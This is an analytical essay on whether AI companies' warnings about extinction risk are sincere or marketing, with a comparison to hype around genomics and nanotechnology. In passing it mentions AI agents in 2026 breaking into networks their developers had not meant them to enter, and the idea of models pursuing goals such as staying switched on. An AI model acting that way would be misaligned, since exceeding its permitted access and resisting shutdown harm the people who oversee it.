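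The column ends by disclosing that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of it. Claude could probably have defended Amodei just as fluently, so the column's conclusion adds nothing to the evidence it cites. Part of that evidence is that investors in Anthropic also fund groups that campaign for AI regulation. We would expect this from a scheme to capture regulators, but also from wealthy people who fear AI and support anyone who promises to be careful with it.

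The fixed-cost argument also depends on how lawmakers write the rule. If it covers only the largest models, most start-ups will pay nothing until they try to build one. The column names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose, but Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year and could easily afford an audit. Its difficulty would have to be something else, perhaps that it cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

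Large AI companies may gain an advantage over smaller rivals without a law. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, argues in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026) that they are building "a wall or a moat" by presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors and chip suppliers. Smaller rivals would then struggle to get money and computing power.

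### One diagnosis, opposite remedies

Amodei wrote that the US government could help competitors discuss the pace of development, because antitrust law restricts agreements between them. Critics on the left and right objected in nearly the same words. Sacks, a venture capitalist who still advises President Trump, wrote, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." From the left, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) described the companies' plans for a joint standards body as "cartelization". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

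They disagree about what to do next. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants the companies to slow down voluntarily and be disciplined by product liability, without a system of government approval. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026), also writing from the right, thinks "capture" is too mild a word because big business created the rules in the first place.

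On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulations. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, likewise sees a more immediate danger in letting AI developers decide how they are governed. Wimbish and Dayen would start by enforcing existing laws, and Hanley and Rao propose their own structure for safety talks.

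The right fears that companies will use the government to escape competition, while the left fears that they will avoid government control. Their agreement about the companies' motives is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each side has reached a conclusion that suits the politics it already had.

### Why gloomy forecasts spread

A frightening forecast can help an industry without anyone planning it. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, describes scientific promises as competing with a growing supply of media for the limited hours people have to read and watch things. Until the mid-1990s, researchers could justify their funding by pointing to economic growth. When that stopped working, they promised to cure cancer and halt ageing. Audétat thinks these promises eventually became too optimistic to be credible, and that stories of "disruption" then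 competed better for attention.

Audétat's main example is a September 2013 study by two Oxford researchers, economist Carl Frey and machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne. They analysed 702 American occupations and estimated that computers put 47 percent of US jobs at risk. In the *Huffington Post* this became the claim that 47 percent of all jobs *will* be automated by 2034, and it soon appeared almost everywhere. In 2014 the Pew Research Center published expert predictions that new jobs would balance the losses, but the press hardly noticed. Audétat says the excitement eventually attracted investment in AI and put pressure on governments to adopt national AI strategies.

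The case shows that a gloomy forecast can benefit an industry even when it is mostly academics and newspapers who produce and spread it. It is less clear that the industry benefited because the forecast was gloomy. As Audétat mentions, the Pew study had no striking number, so "47 percent" may have spread further because it was easy to quote. Replacing workers with machines also appeals to employers, who would save the wages. Nobody gains in the same way from human extinction, so forecasts of extinction may not help the industry as the forecast of job losses did.

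The end of the episode is even harder to reconcile with the idea that fear sells AI. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal showed how a political consultancy had misused Facebook data. Audétat writes that the dramatic forecasts then subsided almost overnight. Harm from existing products seems to have reduced interest in frightening stories about future ones.

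### Deceit or selection

In the strong version of the sales-pitch view, the speakers do not believe their own warnings. Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). In the weak version, the speakers may be sincere, but their warnings persist because the warnings are profitable. Seymour does not doubt Coxon's or Hubinger's good faith. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sell, "intentional or not", and Ball thinks the industry now seems to believe its own myth.

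The weak form does not require anyone to lie. Some people who feared advanced AI a decade ago concluded that nobody should build it, while others concluded that careful people should build it before careless ones did. Only the second group started AI companies, and investors funded them. The people who now run those companies can therefore be sincere about their fear, but they see it as a reason to keep building. Seymour's Jacobin essay describes the same reasoning, in which the risk justifies building.

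This is much easier to believe than a conspiracy, but it is weaker evidence about whether the warnings are true. Smoke alarm makers profit from the fear of fire, and fire is still a real danger. Serazio accepts that the risks can be real. Ball says the real counter-argument concerns the framing and not the probabilities, but the probabilities matter a great deal, because a 10 percent chance of extinction would be alarming under any framing, unlike a one-in-a-billion chance.

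Seymour does offer a reason to think the danger is unreal. He argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, so it cannot form the further goals, such as staying switched on, that the extinction scenario depends on. But a thermostat turns on the heating without having goals, and if a model reliably acts as though it were pursuing a goal, people have to deal with the consequences whether or not the goal is real.

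The two forms predict different behaviour when warnings start to hurt a company's business. If the warnings are only marketing, the company should tone them down once they drive away customers, and it should oppose a rule it had requested if the draft threatens its profits. People at the company should express little fear in private. If the weak form is right, many employees will keep warning even when it hurts the company, and some will resign, as Coxon did. The company will keep building, and will prefer precautions that burden its rivals just as much, such as a joint slowdown.

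That September, Altman said OpenAI would not list its shares on the stock market in 2026, "given everything happening with safety". OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models. Both decisions fit poorly with the strong form, since a company that exaggerates danger to raise money would be expected to raise it. Wimbish and Dayen suspect a financial motive, because OpenAI and Anthropic are spending money so quickly. This could explain the pause, since training is expensive. It explains the delayed listing less well, because a company spending its cash quickly usually needs new investors, though Altman may have feared a low share price. A costly precaution that a company takes alone, without a financial reason, would be better evidence of sincerity.

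## The view that the warnings are sincere

Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist who has blogged about AI risk for more than a decade. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) considers the accusations that talk of danger is meant to advertise the product, distract from present harms or help big companies capture their regulators, and calls all of them "clearly false". He argues that AI experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He adds that the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb. He is right that nobody invented the fear to sell AI, but he overstates what some of his sources show.

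### Worry outside the companies

Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences to show that outsiders share the fear. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half of the respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, had already run it in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

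The 2023 results were a little lower. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. With the wording Alexander quotes, the median answer that year was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports both figures, along with a mean of 50.5 percent from an audience at Harvard that was asked nearly the same question. People who attend an event about extinction are not typical, and a milder form of this selection bias could affect any survey that worried researchers are more willing to answer.

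The survey can't show that outsiders are as worried as insiders, because it did not compare the two groups. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction above 10 percent within ten years, which is gloomier than a 10 percent chance with no deadline. But Alexander's argument doesn't require the two groups to be equally worried. If company marketing had produced the fear, it should be rare among people with no product to sell, but it is common. Academics do gain grants and job offers when AI seems momentous, but they gain much less than people who own shares. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, which people trying to promote their own field would be unlikely to request.

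Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton worked for Google until 2023, when he left to speak freely about the risks, although Alexander writes that neither he nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton was 75, so leaving was probably a smaller sacrifice than it would have been for a younger man. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, is a better example of an outsider. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his 2023 estimate of a "twenty percent probability" of catastrophe. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and puts the chance of doom below 0.01 percent, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). If fear were good advertising, he would have the strongest motive of the three to spread it, though three people are too few to prove much.

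Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo both gave something up when they left OpenAI, which is evidence that their warnings are sincere. As former employees, they can't show what people outside the industry think. Christiano left in 2021 to found a non-profit, and later put the chance of doom at about 50 percent once human-level AI exists. Kokotajlo, who thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that AI kills everyone, quit in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI later dropped the condition, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused.

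### What the leaders said earlier

Alexander says company leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. His earliest evidence is a conversation on 27 October 2013, when Amodei was a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. Amodei and two others met staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to discuss its strategy for making superhuman AI safe. MIRI (2014) published an edited and partly paraphrased transcript.

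Amodei was often the sceptic in that conversation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile, then covers everything with smiley faces once it is powerful enough. Amodei replied that an AI able to make people smile would need a detailed model of what makes them happy, so giving it such a crude goal would be very strange. He also suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would first fail because they misunderstood it. According to MIRI's transcript, he said there may be "some correlation between the AI being safe" and its working.

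He did take the danger seriously. He agreed that an error in a self-modifying AI could distort its purpose, and that an AI could in principle be very capable and care only about making paperclips. He thought the argument depended on how easily people could see what was happening inside an AI. The transcript shows that he spent hours on the problem as a young scientist with no company to promote, but he was not giving the warnings he gives now.

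By 2017 Amodei was much closer to them. The blogger Jeff Kaufman sought him out that year as a machine-learning researcher concerned about AI risk (*Conversation with Dario Amodei*, 2017). The same month, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped the organisations building AI could be made to cooperate on safety, because he feared an arms race. He also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed that OpenAI build a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Amodei was working at OpenAI by then, and Anthropic did not yet exist. His plan for competitors to cooperate came about nine years before the accusation that he wants a cartel.

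Altman's record supports Alexander better than Amodei's does. In a February 2015 blog post, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He was then running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. Both men evidently worried about AI before they could profit from saying so. They may still be exaggerating today, since someone can sincerely hold a fear for ten years and overstate it when that becomes useful.

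### Would a plot pay?

Alexander's claim that the plots would be bad business is plausible but hard to prove. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public when the warnings peaked in September 2026. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) gave a mock list of risk factors for such a share sale, beginning with the chance that the company's products will cause the collapse of civilisation. Capturing the regulators also looked difficult under a president who called the danger a hoax, although a company could be planning for the next president.

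An episode from 2017 supports Alexander's view better than the jokes do. Hedley recalled to the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, could not see how the coalition would help the company beat its competitors, and kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. So the executive most focused on money did not see the idea as a way to make it, as critics now do. But OpenAI was then trying to catch up with Google. An agreement that limits everyone's progress benefits a company more if it is already ahead, which may be one reason Brockman now supports a joint ceiling on AI's intelligence.

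Companies also often try schemes that fail, so one could have tried this plan even if it was a bad one. The argument shows at most that clever executives would probably have noticed the problem.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after spending three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the posts. Resigning cost him his salary and, Alexander estimates, probably millions of dollars in equity. The equity loss may be smaller, because departing employees usually keep the shares they have already earned. He also became famous overnight, when one of his posts drew 24 million views.

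Coxon wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If the warnings were marketing, executives would sound more alarmed in public than in private. Coxon wanted people to take the danger seriously, which gave him a reason to make this claim, but employees of Anthropic and OpenAI and a former Google DeepMind researcher publicly agreed with much of what he said.

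Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied within an hour and a half. He gave his estimate of more than 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. He softened the message by adding that the company was trying its best, and he kept his job. But he risked embarrassing an employer that was about to sell shares, and he had to admit that his own team had not solved its main problem. The admission may also have helped him, since a large unsolved problem is a good argument for a larger team.

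Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of survival. Nobody can offer him that trade, so he gave up nothing by writing this. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do it once the share sale had made them rich.

Within a week Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which asks developers to coordinate on slowing down. Critics on the left and right accused him of wanting a cartel, and the essay gave potential shareholders a reason to hesitate. But the slowdown he proposed would also hold back his rivals, and if they refused, Anthropic could carry on. ABC News carried a report that the companies saw Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious leaders when they needed new capital.

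Altman addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. The speech put him at odds with a president whose goodwill OpenAI needs, but it was not binding on anyone, and most chief executives would welcome such an invitation.

Four days later, the Associated Press quoted an OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, as saying the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Unlike an essay or a speech, a pause gives competitors time to catch up. How much OpenAI lost depends on how long the pause lasted and what it did with the computers, because when it took capacity from Astra in August, it moved most of it to other models. OpenAI's representatives also said they had talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing. If those companies had joined, OpenAI would have lost much less.

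In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Many of these employees own shares, which would probably gain value if the models went on sale, so their fear goes against their financial interest. Critics can answer that calling a model "too powerful to release" is good advertising, but this objection gets weaker the longer a company holds back a model it could be selling.

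These events make it very hard to maintain the strong form of the sales-pitch view, which is that the speakers do not believe what they say. Anyone who holds it would have to explain why a researcher gave up his job to accuse the company he was supposedly helping. Critics with better objections to Alexander accept that the speakers are sincere.

### Believers choose where to work

Worry among AI companies' staff is weaker evidence of danger than it seems, because people choose their employers. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 out of 1,000 AI researchers believe AI will soon transform the world and might destroy it. If 30 percent of them join leading developers because they want to work where they think it matters, and only 5 percent of the other 800 join, the developers will employ 60 believers and 40 others. Believers will then make up three-fifths of the companies' staff but only a fifth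 of the field, even though nobody has lied or learned anything alarming at work. The same effect occurs whenever believers join at a higher rate than others. Kohout (2026), who spent years building AI, thinks the beliefs that pervade the technology world explain many of the industry's contradictions (*Will AI really lead to human extinction?*).

The objection doesn't show that the staff are insincere, but it does make counting worried employees a poor way to measure the danger. Changes of mind are better evidence. Amodei is more worried now than he was in 2013, and he has seen a great deal of AI since then. This evidence is also biased, because employees who become less worried have no reason to resign in public, and no newspaper would cover their change of mind.

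Many people also find it suspicious that someone could believe all this and keep building. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, imagines an outsider asking whether the companies are "some kind of death cult". Alexander's reply, which he calls plan C, is that careful companies should build dangerous AI first, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Buterin objects that this is functionally almost the same as racing to win. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop.

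Buterin's objection is the important one for the question of sincerity. A frightened developer following plan C and an ambitious, unafraid one would hire the same people and buy the same chips for years. Their behaviour would differ only near the end, when the frightened developer would spend its lead on safety and the ambitious one would release its model as soon as customers would pay for it. A developer's decision to keep building is therefore only weak evidence that its warnings are insincere.

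### Beliefs that pay

A sincere belief can also become prominent because it is profitable, as the weak form of the sales-pitch view holds. Old statements don't answer this objection, since investors choose among people who already have their beliefs. Amodei's record shows that he worried before it was profitable, but few people might be listening to him now if his worries had led him to stay in biophysics.

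Someone who thought the only safe course was to close the companies would not be running one, so we should be more suspicious of the leaders' remedies than of their diagnosis. Coxon wanted developers to stop before AI could escape their control. The chief executives asked for audits, standards and a coordinated slowdown, all of which their companies could survive. These measures may be enough, but the executives' broad agreement on them is poor evidence of that.

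### Shared sources

Alexander's independent experts are also less independent than they look. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano backed Coxon and that he had written an influential safety paper with Amodei in 2016. In 2017 the two were OpenAI's entire safety team. The group at the 2013 meeting had discussed Christiano's work for MIRI, and Holden Karnofsky, who was also there, later joined Anthropic. Alexander himself wrote the 2025 forecast *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others.

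The same texts also circulated among the people giving the warnings. At the 2013 meeting, MIRI's director mentioned a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI, and Altman recommended the book in his 2015 post. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes very similar passages from the two. Bostrom points out that humans consist of useful resources and depend on many more, and Altman writes that an AI might wipe us out because its goals could use resources we need. If several people are worried because they read the same argument, a mistake in it would mislead all of them. For the same reason, the hundreds of names on the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* do not amount to hundreds of separate findings.

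Still, people who share an argument can each judge it independently. Amodei heard this one from Yudkowsky in person and rejected parts of it. LeCun has known it for years and rejects nearly all of it. Hinton and Bengio came from outside Yudkowsky's circle and had spent their careers on the technology, so they had good reason to hope the argument was wrong. Their agreement is stronger evidence than Christiano's or Kokotajlo's, but it is still agreement with an argument. Evidence that doesn't depend on that argument has to come from the AI systems themselves, as it did in 2026, when agents broke into networks their developers had not meant them to enter.

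## Promises and fears in genomics and nanotechnology

Nobody yet knows how the largest claims about AI will turn out, but genomics and nanotechnology attracted comparable promises and fears long enough ago that the results are known. Genomics is the study of an organism's complete DNA. Nanotechnology is engineering with structures about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Around 2000, governments and investors put billions of dollars into both fields because of what they expected the technologies to do, and a few prominent people warned that nanotechnology might destroy life on Earth.

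### The hype cycle

Commentators often fit such histories to the *hype cycle*, a curve that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, drew in 1995. A breakthrough brings publicity, and expectations climb to a peak. Early products disappoint, and interest falls into a "trough of disillusionment". The companies that survive improve their products, and the technology climbs a gentler slope to a plateau of ordinary use. Gartner says the cycle often takes three to five years, though some innovations never reach the plateau.

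Most technologies don't follow this curve, so even someone who could tell that AI was near the peak couldn't count on a crash and then a recovery. In 2024 *The Economist* traced breakthrough technologies and estimated that perhaps a fifth go from excitement through despondency to wide adoption. Many others spread without any crash. Of those that fall into the trough, it estimated that six in ten never climb out, so an investor who buys at the bottom expecting a recovery will usually lose money.

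Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the hype cycle in Gartner's own technology databases and found that the records did not match the model well. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared internet telephone calls, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and concluded that hype patterns vary a lot. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference paper, calls the evidence mixed but simulates how a cycle could arise. In the simulation, media attention pushes expectations above performance, disappointment slows adoption, and steady improvement later revives it. This shows that a hype cycle is possible, but not that it is common.

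It is also unclear what the curve measures. Its vertical axis shows "expectations", which have no unit, so Gartner's analysts have to place each technology by judgment. Newspaper articles are easier to count, but they measure attention rather than expectations. In 2001 the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* ran 120 articles on fuel cells, compared with 170 on the death of Princess Diana in 1997. The German-language press then lost interest in fuel cells for buildings, and forecasts for them shrank. But the companies and laboratories working on them mostly carried on as before, because regular conferences and public programmes already existed and people still wanted cleaner energy.

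### deCODE and the promissory economy

A genomics company in the late 1990s typically had scientists and DNA samples but no medicines to sell. Investors had to value it on what it promised, which is why scholars call the field a *promissory economy*. In *Biocapital*, an anthropologist's study of genomics companies in the United States and India, Sunder Rajan (2006) argues that hype in such a field is not simply the opposite of reality, because a start-up has to sell a picture of the future to get the money to try to build it. In *Personalised Medicine and the Economy of Biotechnological Promise*, Sturdy (2017) adds that promises tend to blur the public's interests with those of drug companies. He considers it more helpful to study what promises do than to sort hype from legitimate promise. This is reasonable advice for sociologists, but investors still need to distinguish the two.

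The Icelandic company deCODE Genetics, which the neurologist Kári Stefánsson founded in 1996, is the classic case of promises in genomics. It promised to find disease genes by studying Icelanders, who were supposedly so genetically alike that harmful variants would stand out. The historian of science Fortun recounts in *Open Reading Frames* that Roche signed a deal with deCODE at a ceremony where Iceland's prime minister handed over the pen. The deal was billed at the time as the largest between a genomics company and a big drug firm.

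In March 1998 Iceland's parliament received a bill to create a database of every citizen's medical records and give one company a 12-year monopoly on it. The bill did not name the company, but deCODE's side had drafted it. Doctors and geneticists stopped the first version. After nine months of public argument, parliament passed a revised act by 37 votes to 20. The act presumed that every Icelander, living or dead, had consented, and about 20,000 people, 7 percent of the population, opted out. In van Lente's cycle, a promise usually obliges the engineers who made it, but here much of the obligation fell on the public, who had to supply their records or fill in a form to refuse.

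Icelanders also supplied money. Before deCODE listed its shares, state-owned banks bought some of them, encouraged journalists to spread good news about the company and then resold the shares at rising prices. Fortun reports that some 6,000 Icelanders, about 2 percent of the population, paid between $30 and $65 a share, many of them with second mortgages or other bank loans. The company raised $194 million when it listed on the American Nasdaq exchange in July 2000. The shares opened at $18, rose briefly to about $30 and had fallen to about $9 by early 2001, when anyone who had paid $65 and kept the shares had lost about 86 percent.

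Wall Street calls such shares *story stocks* because their price depends so heavily on the story investors hear. Stories did not matter equally to every company, though. Fortun compared deCODE with two American firms, Celera Genomics and Millennium Pharmaceuticals, over the year to February 2001. Millennium's shares swung less than Celera's and did best of the three. It had more scientific publications than deCODE and alliances with several drug companies. Three companies in one volatile year are limited evidence, but the comparison suggests that investors considered a company's results when it had some.

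deCODE never finished the national database. In 2003 Iceland's Supreme Court upheld a woman's right to keep her dead father's records out of it, and the company lost interest. deCODE went bankrupt in 2009, and the American drug maker Amgen bought it in 2012 for $415 million. By then deCODE's scientists had become some of the most productive in human genetics, working mainly with samples from volunteers. In 2012 they described a rare variant that protects people against Alzheimer's disease. Part of the company's scientific promise therefore came true without the database it had said it needed, although its financial promise failed badly.

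### The share fall of March 2000

Celera was racing the publicly funded Human Genome Project to read all of human DNA, and planned to charge for access to its data. Investors were excited, and according to CNN (2000), Nasdaq's biotechnology index roughly doubled in 1999 and was up another 60 percent at one point in early 2000.

On 14 March 2000, the US president and the British prime minister issued the three-paragraph *Joint Statement by President Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair* (Clinton and Blair, 2000). They said that scientists everywhere should have free access to raw human DNA data and that patents on gene-based inventions would help bring about new medicines. Neither position was new. The public project had been giving its data away for years, and nobody had proposed abolishing the patents.

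The biotechnology index nevertheless fell more than 12 percent that day, and Celera's shares fell 25 percent (CNNfn, *Biotech takes a beating*, 2000). Shares in Incyte, another data company, fell 27 percent (Lewis, *Clinton, Blair Stoke Debate on Gene Data*). BioCentury's *$10.4B knocked off genomics stocks* (2000) blames a false report by MSNBC. After the White House spokesman briefed journalists on the statement, MSNBC paraphrased him as saying that the US patent office had decided scientists could not patent individual genes.

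A trader who knew the report was wrong still had a reason to sell before everyone else did, like a depositor in Merton's sound bank. But a run can ruin a bank, whereas selling Celera's shares could not change patent law. The index regained 3 percent the next day, according to Seachrist. In early April Clinton reaffirmed his support for gene patents and admitted that he and Blair had "crashed the market there for a day". Celera's shares jumped 56 percent that day, to $115.

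Celera's 56 percent rise took its shares only to $115, still below their $142 close on the day of the crash. They had sunk below $74 in between, losing nearly half their remaining value in the three weeks after the false report, when investors had had plenty of time to read the actual statement. The Nasdaq as a whole had peaked on 10 March, and the internet bubble was starting to deflate. One analyst told CNNfn on the day of the crash that some genomics valuations were unsustainable. The rumour probably determined the timing of the fall more than its eventual size.

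Biotechnology companies depended on different promises. *Concentrated Announcements on Clustered Data* (2006) analysed how the shares of a broad set of them reacted to political statements by Clinton and Blair and to a scientific announcement by Celera that spring. Groups of shares responded differently, and investors seemed to use different criteria to judge the growth prospects of drug makers and technology firms. This makes sense, since free data threatens companies that sell data but saves money for those that only use it.

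Celera was lucky to have raised more than $900 million shortly before the crash, by selling new shares at $225 each. The share price soon collapsed, but Celera kept the money and spent it on research. Even a short period of inflated expectations can therefore have lasting effects if a company sells shares during it.

### Francis Collins's patient

Francis Collins, who led the American part of the public project, made some of the most detailed forecasts about what genomics would do for medicine. *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999), from a lecture he gave in May 1999, describes an imaginary visit to the doctor in 2010. The patient, John, is 23, smokes a packet of cigarettes a day and has high cholesterol. His father died at 48. John takes 15 genetic tests from one cheek swab and gets the results in a week. They show a 70 percent lifetime risk of coronary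 artery disease, 2.5 times the average, and a 40 percent risk of lung cancer, six times the average. His doctor prescribes drugs matched to his genes, which bring his heart risk down to normal. The news about lung cancer frightens him into giving up smoking.

In *Has the revolution arrived?*, Collins (2010) looked back at a different and much easier list of his forecasts, six predictions from an old set of slides, and judged that all of them had come true, with some caveats. One prediction was that access to genetic medicine would remain unequal, which was hardly in doubt. Another was that clinics would widely offer genetic tests on embryos and that people would argue about the limits. Clinics had been doing such tests since about 1990, and people were already arguing. A third was that "many" family doctors and other primary-care providers would begin to practise genetic medicine, without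 saying how many. The most impressive prediction was that the United States would ban genetic discrimination, which Congress did for health insurance and employment in 2008.

The lecture is a better test, because it committed Collins to details. Its forecasts about reading DNA did far better than those about medicine:

| Forecast in the 1999 lecture | What happened |
|---|---|
| A working draft of at least 90 percent of the genome by spring 2000 | The White House announced the draft in June 2000 |
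| The complete sequence by 2003 | The project announced completion in April 2003, though scientists closed the last gaps only in 2022 |
| By 2010, tests tell healthy people their risks of common diseases | Companies sold such tests, but Collins admitted that their ability to predict disease was "still quite limited" |
| By 2010, drugs chosen to fit a patient's genes reduce a high heart risk to normal | Genes helped predict the response to just over a dozen drugs, and nothing like John's prescription was routine |
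| By 2010, primary-care providers do most genetic medicine | Collins wrote that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care |
| Learning about a genetic risk persuades a smoker to quit | Hollands and colleagues reviewed trials of this idea in the *BMJ* in 2016 and found no sign that it works |

In the same 2010 article, Collins acknowledged that the consequences for clinical medicine had been "modest", but he didn't count them against his forecasts. Forecasters can truthfully report a perfect score if they choose which predictions to count after the results are known.

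The forecasts about DNA did well because the project could largely make them come true. It had money, machines and a well-defined task, and could hire more people if it fell behind. Collins reported that the cost of sequencing fell about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009, and the technology improved fastest in the years after genomics shares crashed. In 2010 he predicted that sequencing one person's genome would cost less than $1,000 within three to five years. Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, announced in January 2014 that its new system could do it for that price.

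The medical forecasts depended on facts about disease that funding could not change. The genetic tests given to John, Collins's hypothetical patient, are useful because a few genes have large effects. For most common diseases, researchers found hundreds of variants with small effects, each typically raising a person's risk by 10 to 50 percent. If the average person has a 5 percent chance of getting colon cancer, a variant that raises the risk by a fifth brings it to 6 percent. John's doctor would give him the same advice with or without that result. Collins also assumed that people have about 80,000 genes, but the actual number is closer to 20,000.

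The Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention at the US Centers for Disease Control soon responded to the lecture, calling the scenario optimistic because there was little investment in the studies it would require. The forecasts then slipped. In *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins and McKusick (2001) expected genetic prediction to reach mainstream medicine "in the next decade or so". In *A genome story*, written around the tenth anniversary of the draft, Collins hoped for a growing list of benefits over the next one or two decades, "or however long it takes". The expected wait for benefits was 11 years in 1999 and still 10 to 20 years in 2010. Expected dates for AGI have slipped much more slowly.

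In *The Myth of the Biotech Revolution* (2004), the innovation researchers Paul Nightingale and Paul Martin argued that biotechnology was spreading slowly and incrementally, as important technologies usually do, and that governments were basing policy on wildly optimistic expectations. They compared the drug industry's research spending with several measures of output and found that output had not kept pace. Their evidence came from only a few years after the draft genome, when a medicine based on it could hardly have finished its trials, so it gave good reason to doubt the predicted timetable but weaker reason to doubt that the medicines would eventually arrive.

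### What arrived late

Joyner and Paneth (2019), in *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true*, wrote that the predictions in Collins's lecture had not come true. They were right about the predictions as he stated them, but by then some of the benefits had started to arrive, often by a different route than he had predicted.

John's cholesterol is a good example. In 2003, researchers studying French families with dangerously high cholesterol traced the problem to a gene called *PCSK9*. Others found that people born with a faulty copy of the gene have unusually low cholesterol and fewer heart attacks, so blocking the gene's protein looked like a promising treatment. In 2015, US regulators approved the first two drugs that block it. The drugs lower cholesterol in most people who take them, whatever their genes, so doctors don't need to test anyone's DNA. Collins had expected genomics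 to help doctors match drugs to patients, but here it helped drug makers find a protein to target.

A widely effective treatment for cystic fibrosis took even longer. Collins's laboratory helped find the gene responsible in 1989. In his 1999 lecture, he described trials of an existing drug, sodium phenylbutyrate, which never became a standard treatment. In 2019, US regulators approved a combination of three drugs that corrects the faulty protein in about 90 percent of patients.

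Expectations for gene therapy, which tries to treat disease by delivering working genes, fell most dramatically. Audétat writes that its bold promises got "a cold shower" in 2000. Jesse Gelsinger, a teenage volunteer, had died in an American trial in September 1999. US regulators first approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2017, and in 2023 British and US regulators approved a sickle-cell treatment that edits patients' own cells.

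A scorer in 2010 would have marked these promises as failures, but a scorer today should mark them as very late. The difference hardly matters to an Icelander who bought deCODE shares at $65, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to prepare for a technology. It also matters for warnings, because a disaster that comes 15 years later than predicted is still a disaster. But if unlimited delay were allowed, no forecast could ever be marked wrong. A fair scorer should record the missed date as an error and separately check whether what was predicted has happened. John's battery of tests, for instance, is still not part of an ordinary check-up.

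### The trillion-dollar forecast

Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation edited *Societal Implications of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology* (2001), a report on a September 2000 workshop. It made the famous forecast that nanotechnology would account for $1 trillion of goods and services a year within 10 to 15 years, or by about 2015, and would need about two million workers.

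Most of the trillion came from adding up guesses for separate industries, many of them from industry contacts. New materials would bring in $340 billion a year, electronics $300 billion, medicines $180 billion, chemical plants $100 billion and aerospace $70 billion, for a total of $990 billion. The source for the medicines figure, for example, expected about half of all drug production to depend on nanotechnology in some way, and the forecast included the full value of those drugs.

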